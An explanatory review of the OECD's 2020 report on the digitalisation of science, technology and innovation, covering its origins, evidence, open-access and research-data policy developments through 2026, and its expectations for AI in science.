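# The OECD report "The Digitalisation of Science, Technology and Innovation" (2020)

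## What is the report, and why did the OECD write it?

*The Digitalisation of Science, Technology and Innovation* (2020) is a 182-page report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It covers how digital technology was changing research and innovation in the late 2010s, and what governments should do about it. "Digitalisation" means the spread of digital tools and data through an activity, and the changes this brings. The report covers activities ranging from work in university laboratories and factories to the funding of research by ministries, a field that policy makers call science, technology and innovation (STI). It discusses artificial intelligence (AI) throughout, as one of several digital technologies.

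### The OECD and its science committee

The OECD is an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, most of them rich. Its staff gather comparable statistics, study what governments do and suggest improvements. Ambassadors from the member countries sit on a Council that oversees the work, according to the OECD's *Members and partners* page.

Committees of national officials do much of the OECD's detailed work. The relevant one for this report is the Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy (CSTP), which dates from 1972. The OECD's *Participation Plan* (2025) lists Brazil, China, India and South Africa, which are not OECD members, among the committee's regular participants. The committee oversees four specialist groups, which cover statistics, biotechnology and nanotechnology, innovation policy, and international scientific co-operation.

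OECD staff wrote the 2020 report, delegates to the Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy (CSTP) commented on drafts, and the committee then cleared the text for release. The report is neither an OECD Decision, which has legal force, nor a Recommendation, which has none but which member countries negotiate and agree on by consensus. Its statements about what governments should do are advice, and no government has to follow them or reply.

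The OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy* (2023) rated the committee's relevance "high" and its effectiveness "medium to high", but found that a fraction of its products accounted for most of its influence on policy. The evaluators found that influence mainly in statistics, tax incentives for research, reviews of national innovation systems, and "mission-oriented" policy, which directs research at a stated social goal. They did not list digitalisation. They advised the committee to find out why so many of its outputs saw limited use.

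### From Daejeon to publication

The report originated at a meeting of science ministers in Daejeon, South Korea, on 20 and 21 October 2015. The official French text of their statement, the OECD's *Déclaration de Daejeon sur les politiques de la science, de la technologie* (2015), lists 52 countries and the European Union as participants. The ministers agreed that digital technologies were revolutionising science, technology and innovation by changing how scientists work and publish and by opening research to the public.

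Alistair Nolan, the OECD official who edited the 2020 report, is paraphrasing when he writes that the ministers asked the OECD to monitor this transformation. The declaration's English wording, in HeraldK's *Full text of Daejeon Declaration on Science, Technology, and Innovation Policies* (2015), invites the OECD to do narrower things: study how to promote open access to publicly funded research, improve the statistics on science and innovation, and work out policies for new production technologies and for a bio-based economy. Four of the report's later chapters correspond closely to these items. The declaration does not mention artificial intelligence.

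The work then became part of a second, much larger effort, the Going Digital project. Gurría (2019), in *Remarks by Angel Gurría*, a speech he gave as OECD Secretary-General, traced the project to a ministerial meeting in Cancún in 2016. It examined the economic and social effects of digital technology across the whole of government, and its first phase ran through 2017 and 2018. The OECD published the project's main report, *Going Digital*, in 2019. Lesher, Gierten and Attrey, who drafted it, list 14 participating committees, including the CSTP, with the Committee on Digital Economy Policy in the lead. The report has seven policy themes: access, use, innovation, jobs, social prosperity, trust and market openness. Nolan presents the 2020 volume as a complement to *Going Digital* that covers science and innovation at length.

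In November 2018 the OECD and Oslo Metropolitan University held a workshop in Oslo on emerging digital topics for science policy. Morten Irgens, a professor at the university, arranged the sponsorship. Nolan, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues acknowledge that many of the ideas from the workshop went into the report. Its influence shows in the more speculative passages, especially those on blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single party controls.

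The main conclusions were settled by March 2019. *Fostering Science and Innovation in the Digital Age* (2019), an OECD policy brief from that month, contains most of the recommendations and cites the full report as forthcoming. The CSTP declassified the report on 12 August 2019 by written procedure, which means delegates approved its release without meeting. The OECD published it on 11 February 2020.

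### The seven chapters

The authors all worked in the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation.

1. "An overview of key developments and policies", by Alistair Nolan
2. "How are science, technology and innovation going digital? The statistical evidence", by Fernando Galindo-Rueda
3. "Digital technology, the changing practice of science and implications for policy", by Carthage Smith
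4. "Digital innovation: Cross-sectoral dynamics and policy implications", by Dominique Guellec, Caroline Paunov and Sandra Planes-Satorra
5. "Artificial intelligence, digital technology and advanced production", by Alistair Nolan
6. "Digitalisation in the bioeconomy: Convergence for the bio-based industries", by James Philp
7. "The digitalisation of science and innovation policy", by Michael Keenan, Dmitry Plekhanov, Fernando Galindo-Rueda and Daniel Ker

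The report surveys AI in science in a section of Chapter 1, the overview, rather than in a separate chapter. The section is about two pages long, including a box on research grants. Chapter 2 adds some counts of scientific papers about AI. Chapter 5, despite its title, is about AI in manufacturing.

### The argument

Nolan's case for the volume begins with the economy. Growth in labour productivity, the output per hour of work, had been slowing in many OECD countries for decades, and populations were ageing. Nolan expected the dependency ratio, the number of people outside working age relative to the number within it, to double over the following 35 years. If each worker has to support more people, each has to produce more to maintain living standards.

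Ageing also affects science through the public budget. As the costs of an older population rise, governments have less left for discretionary spending, which includes research. Nolan thought that public support for science might stagnate or shrink relative to national income, and that prolonged slow growth could have the same effect. He also worried that a given amount of research effort may now yield less new knowledge than it once did, though economists dispute this. If so, a country would have to spend more to keep up the same pace of discovery when it can least afford to, and anything that makes research more efficient would become more valuable.

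Digital tools make it easier to find, share and recombine ideas. Youn and colleagues (2015), whom Nolan cites, saw signs in US patents that inventors increasingly combine what already exists. Researchers can also use digital tools to simulate things before building them. A materials scientist, for example, can model an alloy's fine structure to predict its properties. Digital tools also let very large groups work together. In an extreme case, a 2015 paper from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had 5,154 authors.

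The last step is a condition. Nolan expects benefits only "so long as complementary policies receive proper attention", and most of the report is about those policies:

- **Data.** AI systems need large amounts of data in formats that machines can read, while many companies cannot analyse what they hold and do not want to share it. Nolan wants governments to publish more of their own data and to broker voluntary sharing agreements.
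- **Skills.** Specialists in AI and data were scarce, and industry was competing for the people whom science needed.
- **Computing.** Only 27 countries had a machine among the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers. Nolan suggests cheap or free trial access for small firms.
- **Public research.** Government money kept AI research going through decades when it produced little. Business now spends far more on AI, but mostly on applications.

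Nolan has better evidence for the condition than for the promise. Digital technology was already available, but most firms were not using it. A 2015 survey of 4,500 German businesses found that only 4% had digitalised and networked their production or planned to. Among 60 American manufacturers that Atkinson and Ezell (2019) examined, 5% had mapped where AI could help them and were working out how to get the data, while 56% had no plans to. These figures make it hard to believe that better tools alone would raise productivity.

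The argument is awkward because it starts from tight public budgets and ends with a list of things for governments to pay for. Nolan could reply that modest spending on data standards or skills makes the rest of the research budget go further, and that may well be right. But Chapter 1 contains no estimate of what the whole package would cost or how much extra research it would buy, so a finance ministry would have little basis for deciding whether to fund it.

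Nolan also describes how digitalisation might go wrong. Rich countries could pull further ahead in science because they own the expensive instruments that generate data. Linked software systems could fail unpredictably, as in the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when interacting trading algorithms briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off stock markets. He concedes that there is little evidence on how likely or how serious such outcomes are, and asks for more study. He leaves out automation, jobs and inequality because they already have a vast literature.

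### What kind of evidence is it?

In the executive summary, the OECD calls digitalisation "the most significant vector of innovation" in firms, science and governments. No single statistic could establish that, and the report draws on very mixed material.

The firmest evidence is official statistics on research spending, graduates and business use of technology, which countries collect using shared definitions. Their main weakness is that they can be out of date. Nolan's chart of research spending, for example, ends in 2015. The OECD's own survey of scientific authors is more recent, with a round in 2018, but more tentative. The OECD's *Measuring the Digital Transformation* labels its measure of big-data use experimental and describes the survey as a way of exploring new topics. The survey can show whether a practice is common or rare, but it is a weak basis for ranking countries.

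Some of the statistics are also weaker evidence than they may seem. In OECD research that Nolan summarises, companies that used advanced digital technologies had double the odds of reporting an innovation. Double the odds is less than double the chance. If firms without the technology had a 50% chance of reporting an innovation, firms with it would have a chance of about 67%. The link also doesn't show that the technology caused the innovation, since inventive, well-run firms are likely to buy new technology anyway. The chart of this link in Chapter 2 covers only Canada in 2014.

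The report also draws extensively on earlier OECD work. The organisation's *Science, Technology and Innovation Outlook* for 2018 had a chapter with the same title as Chapter 7, and another on AI in science by King and Roberts, on which Nolan's section relies heavily. There is nothing improper in this, and reports of this kind exist partly to gather such work in one place. But when an OECD chapter cites an OECD paper for a claim, the reader has only one source for it.

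About 30 of the 79 references in Chapter 1 are newspaper, magazine or blog pieces, and six are talks from the Oslo workshop. The claim that a seven-day weather forecast in 2018 was as accurate as a two-day forecast 50 years earlier comes from the website of a Boston television station. The figure of more than a million people working at companies that label data for machine learning comes from a *Bloomberg Businessweek* article. The claim that virtual reality cut a six-year design process to six months comes from Bell Helicopter itself. These sources do little harm as illustrations, and in 2018 there was not much else to cite on topics as new as blockchain in science. But the proposals on blockchain rest largely on talks and news features about projects that had barely started, so they deserve much less weight than the chapter on statistics.

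### What the date leaves out

The committee cleared the text in August 2019, which is also the date of the latest source in Chapter 1, so the report does not mention COVID-19. Nolan mentions "new pandemics" once, in a list of health threats that science might help to address. The CSTP next met at ministerial level in Paris in April 2024. For that meeting, the background note to the OECD's *Declaration on Transformative Science, Technology and Innovation Policies* (2024) refers back to the Daejeon vision of digital science and adds that "the world is a different place".

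The overview also omits large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. For the state of AI, Nolan relies on a 2018 blog post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who judged that AI did not yet understand language as well as a four-year-old. ChatGPT, which brought language models to the general public, came out in November 2022, 33 months after the report.

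## How did the report propose to open up publications and research data?

The report has more original data on open science than on any other topic. In Chapter 3, Carthage Smith divides open science into three pillars: open access to publications, better access to research data, and wider public engagement in research. In Chapter 2, Fernando Galindo-Rueda presents the OECD's own survey of how far scientists had already moved towards open science.

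### How open was science in 2018?

In the last quarter of 2018, OECD staff sent an online questionnaire to a large random sample of people who had published scholarly work. Nearly 12,000 replied. This was the second round of the International Survey of Scientific Authors (ISSA), and Galindo-Rueda gives its preliminary results. The analysts took 36 questions, looked for answers that tended to go together, and reduced them to four underlying habits:

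- using everyday digital tools to find papers and work with colleagues
- making data and code available to others
- using or developing unconventional data and computing methods
- keeping up an online presence

Computer scientists led on advanced computing, life and physical scientists on sharing, and scholars in the social sciences, arts and humanities on online presence. A field could therefore be very digital in one respect and hardly digital in another.

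Most sharing was informal, between colleagues. In every field, fewer than half of respondents had supplied data or code to a journal or publisher in support of their paper. Fewer than 30% used a standard procedure through which others could request access, and about 10% attached a licence, without which other people can't tell how they may use the data. The true rates may be lower, since people who care about digital tools are probably more willing to fill in a survey about them. The OECD followed its own advice by releasing the data and code along with *The 2018 OECD International Survey of Scientific Authors* (2020), a paper on the survey's methods.

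The OECD studied access to publications using a random sample of 100,000 documents from 2016, sorted by the authors' country. A year after publication, readers still had to subscribe or pay a fee for 60% to 80% of the content. Free journals were especially common in Brazil and much of Latin America. British authors relied more on repositories, which are online archives for depositing copies of papers.

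Scientists were mostly hopeful about digitalisation. They expected it to help them collaborate across borders and to make research more efficient. They were less sure that it would bring science closer to the public. They also disliked the idea of employers rating them on their digital "footprint" of citations and downloads. Younger scientists were more positive than older ones on everything except careers and rewards. A sizeable minority also feared premature release of findings, a celebrity culture, and a few companies gaining control of scientists' data and working tools.

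### Publications and careers

Journals have traditionally recovered their costs from readers, mainly through library subscriptions. The web cut the cost of an extra copy almost to nothing, but the number of journals and the total bill kept growing. Smith notes that only richer institutions could keep up. Some research funders responded with mandates. In 2018, a group of them called cOAlition S launched Plan S, which requires anyone who accepts their money to make the resulting papers free to read as soon as they are published.

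Complying with a funder's open-access rules may hurt a scientist's career. Universities hire and promote largely on the strength of papers in prestigious journals, many of which charge for access, so a young biologist with a Plan S grant could be required to publish openly while a future employer would prefer a paper in a subscription journal. Galindo-Rueda found that authors in fully open-access journals reported significantly lower earnings. This doesn't show that open access reduced their earnings, because they may also differ in age, field or country, but it fits his view that prestige reinforces itself.

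Smith proposes matching mandates with incentives, above all by judging an article on its merits rather than by the journal it appeared in. He says little about who should move first. If only one university stopped rewarding publication in famous journals, its staff would be at a disadvantage when applying for jobs elsewhere.

Smith also worries about predatory journals, which charge authors a fee and do little or no checking. The librarian Jeffrey Beall started the best-known list of them in 2008, but updates stopped in 2017. Smith wants someone to identify such journals publicly but does not say who.

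Smith's most ambitious idea is tiered publication. Scientists would post early results as preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Colleagues would comment openly, and only a fraction of the papers would go on to formal publication. Physicists and astronomers already worked partly this way. The idea is attractive because scientists can't read everything that is published. Smith notes that biomedical researchers published more than 1.2 million papers in 2016, while the average scientist reads about 250 a year.

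The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private American funder of biomedical research, has since gone a good way towards this. Karatzia (2026) describes its new policy in *Plan S*, the annual review of cOAlition S. The institute's scientists must post a first preprint and then a revised one, and the institute will generally read a preprint instead of the journal article when it reviews their work. That also deals with the career problem, at least inside one institution. cOAlition S reports from its own consultation that researchers are ready for preprints and open review, provided they get recognition for them, which is much the same condition Smith set.

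### Has open access grown?

Publications have become more open, though by less than the headline figure suggests. STM's *OA Dashboard*, from the publishers' trade association, covers 4.2 million articles, reviews and conference papers from 2025. Publishers made the final version of 44% free from the start, which the industry calls "gold" open access. Another 6% were free in some other way, such as a copy in a repository, and about half were behind a paywall.

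STM's *Total View* covers a longer period, from 2014 to 2024. The gold share rose from 14% to 40% and the subscription-only share fell from 70% to 54%, so other kinds of free access must have shrunk from 16% of papers to 6%. Some gold articles probably replaced papers that readers could already have found free in a repository. The drop may also be partly because some publishers impose an embargo, a waiting period before a free copy may appear, and recent papers have had less time to clear it.

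The paywalled half persists largely because of where research is growing. STM's *Gold OA continues to drive open access growth as the market matures* points to China and India, whose rising output sustains subscription-only publishing. In a 2025 comment at The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, a consultant who helps compile the figures wrote that subscription-only papers had jumped in 2024 and attributed much of the rise to China, where open access is less common than the world average. Plan S does not bind most of these researchers. It has grown from 12 funders to 28, but cOAlition S lists members only in Europe, North America, Jordan, Zambia, South Africa and Australia.

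The United States has moved further by regulation. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, used to let journals keep papers behind a paywall for up to 12 months. Columbia University's *NIH Public Access Policy Changes* explains that the peer-reviewed version of any manuscript accepted after 1 July 2025 must now be free in the PubMed Central repository on the day of publication. Shaw's *Ready to Publish?* (2026) reports that requirements that took effect by 31 December 2025 ended such embargoes for US federally funded research generally.

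### Do author fees just move the barrier?

Journals need money for editing and for organising peer review. If readers don't pay, authors usually pay a fee once a journal accepts their paper. Smith thought a sustainable "author pays" model would need better information about costs, but he did not discuss authors who cannot afford the fee.

Publication fees have become the main objection to open access as it now works. Shaw, a librarian at Northwestern University, found fees as high as $12,850 for one paper. In *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy*, Ryus and Melnick (2026) accept that the NIH rule lets more people read science but argue that it could limit who can afford to publish. In *NIH open-access rule could cost researchers $104M a year, analysis finds*, Twenter (2026) reported that estimate and named early-career researchers among those the cost would affect.

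Defenders of the rule correctly reply that it doesn't require anyone to pay. Emory University's *NIH Public Access Policy* states that depositing a manuscript in PubMed Central is free and satisfies the policy. This is less helpful in practice, because Shaw writes that journals which allow immediate free deposit are "relatively uncommon" and that some publishers now insist on the paid option. Authors have some legal support. SPARC (2026), a group that campaigns for open access, cites the federal purpose licence, a standing right of the government to use work it has funded. But a journal can still reject a paper if its author won't accept the journal's terms.

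A second reply is that institutions can pay in bulk. Under a "transformative agreement", a library's payment to a publisher covers both reading and open publishing, so its researchers are not charged. STM counts more than 338,000 papers published this way in 2025, a little under a fifth of all gold articles. These deals help only authors whose institutions can afford them. The Plan S funders now say that tight university budgets make the deals harder to sustain. In January 2025, the British foundation Wellcome stopped allowing its open-access grants to be spent on them.

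The more complete solution is "diamond" open access, which charges neither readers nor authors because funders or universities pay the costs directly. Karatzia describes a European support centre for such journals, which opened in Madrid in January 2025, and a plan to expand Open Research Europe, the European Commission's free publishing platform. Nine Plan S funders agreed to help pay for the platform's next phase, which is planned to launch in autumn 2026. These efforts are small compared with commercial publishing and depend on funders continuing to pay.

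On the whole, the objection holds against fees, though not against open access itself. cOAlition S concedes in its strategy for 2026–2030 that reliance on author fees and bulk deals has raised costs and put researchers in poorer institutions and regions at a disadvantage. The funders are now reviewing the principles of Plan S in light of this. They have had less success with the secrecy over prices that Smith noted. In 2022 they set up a service for comparing journals' fees, but they closed it in April 2025 because too few journals and users took part.

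American officials want to limit the fees directly. The NIH director announced a cap on the publication costs that grants may cover. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) records that the White House budget office went further on 29 May 2026, when it and 41 other agencies proposed new rules for federal grants. Authors Alliance's *Grant Accounting as Publishing Policy* (2026) explains that grants could no longer pay author fees unless a law required it or the agency approved the individual case. Publishers might respond by accepting free deposit, or they might keep charging, which would hurt scientists with no other source of money. McLean's *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal on 7 December.

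### Research data

The OECD has called for access to publicly funded research data since 2006. Its original guidelines contained 13 principles, and Smith treats the FAIR principles as their essence. Data should be:

- **Findable.** The data set has a permanent identifier and a description that people and search engines can read.
- **Accessible.** There is a known way to obtain it, which may include asking permission.
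- **Interoperable.** Its formats and terms match those of other data sets, so that researchers can combine them.
- **Reusable.** It comes with enough documentation, and a clear enough licence, for a stranger to use it properly.

FAIR data need not be open. A hospital can publish a full description of a data set and the conditions for using it while restricting access to the records. Smith's rule is "as open as possible and as closed as necessary". People usually defend this rule on grounds of privacy, but Smith is also concerned about the cost of maintaining data, which rises with volume, when much of the data will probably never be useful to anyone else.

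Most of that cost falls on data repositories. The OECD studied almost 50 of them and concluded that governments should treat repositories as part of the basic infrastructure of research and that each needs a clear business model. Many begin with a short project grant and struggle when it ends. Companies can also run repositories, but Smith warns against letting one company become a monopoly. He does not estimate how much funding would be adequate.

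He then lists four obstacles that keep researchers from sharing, each with remedies:

| Obstacle | The problem | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Scientists doubt other people's data, or fear misuse of their own | Track and cite data; accredit repositories; hold public discussions about consent and privacy |
| Burden | Preparing and finding data takes time, skill and money | Fund repositories for the long term; require data management plans and pay for them |
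| Credit | Careers depend on papers, and data sets earn little reward | Count data sharing in evaluations; create careers for data specialists |
| Legal rules | Scientists and ethics boards are unsure what privacy law allows | Use trusted intermediaries and standard agreements; put legal and data experts on ethics boards |

The list comes from a 2015 workshop on sharing data in dementia research, so it may fit medicine better than fields such as geology. The survey supports parts of it. Respondents named time and money as strong barriers, and those in the health sciences cited privacy and ethics. The survey matches the list less well on credit, because Smith sees little incentive to share, while respondents named career goals and colleagues' expectations as leading reasons for giving access. Perhaps sharing earns goodwill among colleagues but counts for little in formal promotions, though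 the published results don't show whether this is so.

### A health data set that resists anonymisation

Privacy is the hardest part of keeping data "as closed as necessary". Researchers used to rely on informed consent and the removal of names to protect it, but Smith thinks both protections are weakening.

Suppose a hospital in a town of 80,000 people wants to share patient records with dementia researchers. It deletes names and addresses but keeps each patient's sex, year of birth and week of admission. If ages are spread evenly over 80 years, about 1,000 residents share a birth year, and 500 of those are the same sex. If one in ten goes into hospital during the year, that leaves 50 people, about one per week. Anyone who knows that a neighbour went into hospital in early March could probably pick out the right record.

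Now the researchers want to link the records to pharmacy purchases and benefit payments, to look for signs that appear before the diagnosis. Linking makes the data far more useful, but it also adds details that could identify a patient. Removing those details would remove the information the researchers need. They also can't easily go back to the patients for consent, since some have died and others can no longer give it.

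An ethics board can decide whether the study should happen at all. It can ask whether the question justifies the risk and whether the month of admission would do instead of the week. It can also refuse a use that is lawful but that patients would find objectionable. Smith wants boards to have data experts for this reason, and he would have them carry out the impact assessments that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for high-risk uses of personal data. (Under the regulation itself, that duty falls on the organisation in charge of the data.)

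A secure access facility, or "safe haven", then limits the risks. Smith cites the one that Scotland's health service runs. In a typical safe haven, approved researchers analyse the records inside a closed computer system and cannot copy them out. Staff check each table of results before releasing it, so that no cell represents a single patient. The data are still not anonymous, but far fewer people have the chance to identify a patient. Research is slower this way, and outside scientists cannot simply download the data to check a finding.

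### The 2021 Recommendation

The OECD followed the report with a weightier document on 20 January 2021, when its Council adopted a revised Recommendation on access to publicly funded research data, replacing the 2006 text. According to the OECD, it now also covers the algorithms, models and software needed to interpret the data. Thorley's summary, *Access to Research Data from Public Funding*, says that data should be open by default, or else as open as possible, and free of charge. Governments should also maintain repositories, build careers for data specialists, and reward researchers who share their data.

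These are very close to Smith's remedies, but the similarity is weak evidence that his chapter influenced governments, because Smith drew on the same work as the revision. The OECD prepared the revision through a separate study, with its own policy survey, workshops and national case studies. Countries that sign up to the Recommendation should do their utmost to carry it out, and the OECD has since published a toolkit to help them. Thorley expected the CSTP to report to the Council in 2026 on the countries' progress.

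### Open research as AI training data

Smith mentions that several countries had relaxed copyright law to let researchers mine large collections of text and data. He did not foresee how much AI companies would want the same material. The OECD now argues that poor access to good data holds AI back, and it wants governments to widen access while protecting privacy and intellectual property.

A paper can be free to read without it being clear whether a company may train a model on it. Many open-access papers carry the CC BY licence, which allows any reuse as long as the user credits the author. Supporters of AI training can argue that open access was meant for exactly this kind of reuse, while critics can answer that there is no obvious way to credit the millions of papers used to train a model, and that companies would profit from publicly funded work. The Plan S funders, known as cOAlition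 S, have not taken a side, but their strategy lists a joint position on AI training as something they might develop.

Many open-access papers still restrict reuse. Delta Think, a publishing consultancy, estimates in *How Open Is “Open” Over Time?* (2026) that about 55% of open-access output has a permissive licence, a share that has fallen slightly in recent years. If about half of new papers are free to read, roughly a quarter of all new papers allow broad reuse.

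### Public engagement

Smith gives less space to his third pillar, which also has less evidence behind it. His best example is Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins on screen. In 2011, players worked out the structure of a Mason-Pfizer monkey virus protein, which scientists had been unable to determine. The players needed no training in biochemistry, because the software displayed the molecule as a shape to manipulate and scored each attempt.

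That scoring helps with Smith's main worry about citizen science, the quality of the work, because a bad fold gets a bad score whoever made it. Many other projects have no such check, and he concedes that nobody yet knew which kinds of research suited amateurs or who should own a valuable result. The public can also help choose research questions. When New Zealand ran a national campaign to set research priorities, citizens asked for more work on how to care for elderly people rather than on new drugs for them.

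## What did the report expect AI to do for science, and what has happened since?

Open science lets researchers get more out of others' existing work. Nolan thought AI might go further by making new research faster and cheaper. He thought this was especially needed because some economists believed that the same research effort was producing less new knowledge than before.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

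That belief rests largely on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, which Nolan knew from a 2017 draft. They define research productivity as the growth rate of some useful result divided by the number of researchers working on it. Their best-known case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip grew steadily for decades, doubling about every two years. But by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

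Nolan cites one dissenter, Tim Worstall, who argued in a 2016 *Forbes* column that ideas are not getting harder to find "unless you measure by ideas already found". Any single technology eventually runs short of improvements, so a study that follows one technology for long enough will probably find falling returns. For example, an economist who tracked only steam engines in 1900 might have found falling returns and missed electricity.

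Bloom and his colleagues offer a partial answer from health research. They measured years of life saved, which includes the effect of every new kind of treatment, and still found that each year saved required more clinical trials and papers over time.

The OECD returned to the question in *Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2023), a book of 34 essays. It grew out of a project that began in late 2019, partly to update the organisation's earlier work on AI in science. Nolan explains in his overview that Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund applied Bloom's method to German firms and found that research productivity fell by 5.2% a year between 1992 and 2017. At that rate, a country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep economic growth constant. In Chinese firms, research productivity fell by 23.8% a year from 2001 to 2019, but by only 7.3% a year over the most recent decade.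 By contrast, another study in the book found that Italian academics became more productive in most fields.

The decline looks real on Bloom's measure, but the remedy depends on the cause. In the drug industry, for example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though DNA sequencing, chemical screening and computer-aided design spread widely or became far cheaper. Jack Scannell, another contributor, mainly blames the success of older drugs. They become cheap when their patents expire but work as well as ever, so a new drug has to compete with a growing list of cheap ones. Companies then turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has long failed. If Scannell is right, better tools will help only when they speed up the step that holds back the rest. He expected AI to have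 a modest effect on the industry's productivity in the near term.

### A laboratory that plans its own experiments

Nolan's main source on AI in science, a 2018 chapter by King and Roberts, centres on a closed loop. Software proposes an experiment, a robot runs it, and the software uses the result to update its model and propose the next experiment.

The software has to decide which experiment would be most useful. Suppose a chemist wants the recipe that turns the most raw material into a drug ingredient. The model predicts a yield of 70% for recipe A, give or take 2 points, and 60% for recipe B, give or take 20. Recipe A will probably not get much above 72%, while B could reach 80%. One simple rule is to add the margin of error to the prediction and try the recipe with the higher total, which here is B. If B yields only 45%, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes and the robot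 may try A next. King and Roberts describe a family of such methods, called Bayesian optimisation, which balance using what already works against exploring what nobody has tried.

Nolan took three expected gains from their chapter:

- **Faster discovery.** Automated systems can generate and test thousands of hypotheses in parallel, while a person can consider only a few at a time.
- **Cheaper experiments.** The software can weigh what an experiment would teach against what it would cost.
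- **Better records.** Robots log every step at no extra cost. When people do the recording, it adds up to 15% to the cost of an experiment, and they still rarely document all their procedures and errors.

King expected the benefits to be greatest in fields that need many experiments, such as molecular biology and chemical engineering. He had first-hand knowledge of the technology and a stake in it, having helped to build Adam, a robot that in 2009 became the first machine to form a scientific hypothesis and confirm it with its own experiments.

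### Results that nobody can explain or check

A model may correctly predict that an alloy will resist corrosion without showing why. The prediction is enough for a manufacturer, but a scientist wants the reason because it might apply to other alloys. Nolan thought better software might not always reveal the reason, because a model's predictions might depend on laws that scientists have not yet discovered or that are too complex for even experts to follow.

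King and Roberts were less worried. They pointed to LIME, a technique that makes small changes to a model's inputs to find which ones alter its prediction. But LIME shows only which inputs affected the prediction, and a scientist would still have to work out why they matter in nature. King and Roberts also noted that science had inscrutable results before AI. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem ran to more than 100 pages, and by their account other mathematicians needed years to verify it.

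Nolan also wanted open research data so that outsiders could check an algorithm's conclusions, since they have little basis for trusting a conclusion if they cannot see the data behind it.

King and Roberts's chapter also includes a box by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who was much more sceptical. He warned that deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, needed large amounts of data, failed in unfamiliar situations and could rarely tell causes from correlations. Nolan's section on AI in science leaves out his warning.

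### Computing, skills and data

Nolan asked governments for policies in three areas. The first was computing power, because private companies had the largest machines and research teams and mostly worked on profitable problems. This imbalance has grown. In the 2023 book, Nolan reports that almost 70% of new American PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

The second was skills. King and Roberts complained that few students learned any logic, and that universities taught statistics as a set of recipes for choosing a test. They wanted conversion courses for graduates of other disciplines. Training still lags well behind use. Aiken (2026) cites a global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier, while only 27% thought they had adequate training.

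The third was data in standard, machine-readable formats. None of these policies depends on a particular kind of AI, so they have held up better than the predictions about robots.

The statistics in the 2020 report are now mainly of historical interest. Galindo-Rueda found that the annual number of AI-related publications grew by 150% between 2006 and 2016, compared with 50% for all science, so AI's share of scientific output rose by about two-thirds. In 2016, China produced 27% of AI-related papers, the European Union 19%, the United States 12% and India 11%. The order was different for the most-cited 10% of these papers, of which the European Union produced 25% and the United States 21%, both down from 2006.

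He also estimated that AI-related funding in 2017 was about $820 million at the US National Institutes of Health (3.6% of its research funding) and $388 million at the US National Science Foundation (7.3%).

The publication figures come from keyword searches, which don't distinguish papers that improve AI from papers that merely use it. They show that researchers were paying more attention to AI, but not whether AI was making research more productive.

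### The "dark sides"

Four of the harms that Nolan feared from digitalisation involve AI or the software around it.

The first is poor workmanship. AI experts were scarce and expectations were high, so people without the necessary training were deploying systems that were often unreliable or unsafe. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist who spoke at the Oslo workshop, proposed automating the design of AI so that non-experts could build dependable systems. This could prevent some common mistakes, but users would have to trust automation that they would struggle to check.

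Software was also becoming too complex to verify. Before 2000, American aviation officials examined an old air traffic control computer and learned that only two people at IBM had known its software, and both had retired. Nolan quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who expected verification to become even harder as AI systems that keep learning replaced fixed programs.

Dual use means the same technology can help or harm. AI can predict cyberattacks or improve malware, and synthetic biology can cure diseases or make them deadlier. Nolan models a response on the Asilomar conference, which the biochemist Paul Berg convened after helping to invent a way of combining DNA from different organisms. The conference led to a moratorium on the most dangerous experiments until the science improved.

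The last concern was that the gap between countries could widen, since few had leading supercomputers. Nolan did not think this was certain. Automated laboratories are expensive, which favours rich countries, but some accept samples and instructions from scientists elsewhere, who might not need to own one.

Nolan had little evidence for these outcomes in 2020, but there was more by 2023. In the later book, Nolan describes how researchers at a drug company used an AI model built to avoid toxic molecules to search for them instead. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 molecules similar to the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of them, but they noted that many companies sell synthesis services under weak regulation. The gap between countries was visible in AI conference papers, of which sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 0.03% in 2020, compared with 22% for North America.

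Nolan's 2020 chapter does not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI and be unable to correct or stop it. The closest passage, headed "unmanageable machine ecologies", is about errors spreading through connected software. Nolan quotes Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, a book largely about machines more intelligent than people, but only on software verification. King and Roberts had explicitly limited their discussion to systems built for specific tasks because, they wrote, AI as capable as an adult human was generally thought to be decades away.

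### The first big successes needed no laboratory

Nolan expected AI to help most where experiments were numerous. Some of AI's most striking successes have instead come in mathematics, which needs no experiments. His section on AI in science mentions mathematics only once, in connection with a 1970s program.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November, mathematicians had a proof, produced with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

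*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) plausibly suggests that such fields lead because checking a result has become easy. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language called Lean, and a computer then verifies every step. The local smoothing proof was in Lean a day after the models found it. This removes most of the kind of doubt people had about Wiles's proof, since nobody has to follow the whole argument to know that it is valid. People may still struggle to understand why the theorem is true, so Nolan's concern about explanation remains.

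Other sciences have no equivalent of Lean. Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which outside researchers had made 736 by the time of the announcement. A computer can propose a crystal in moments, but someone still has to make it and measure its properties. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders.

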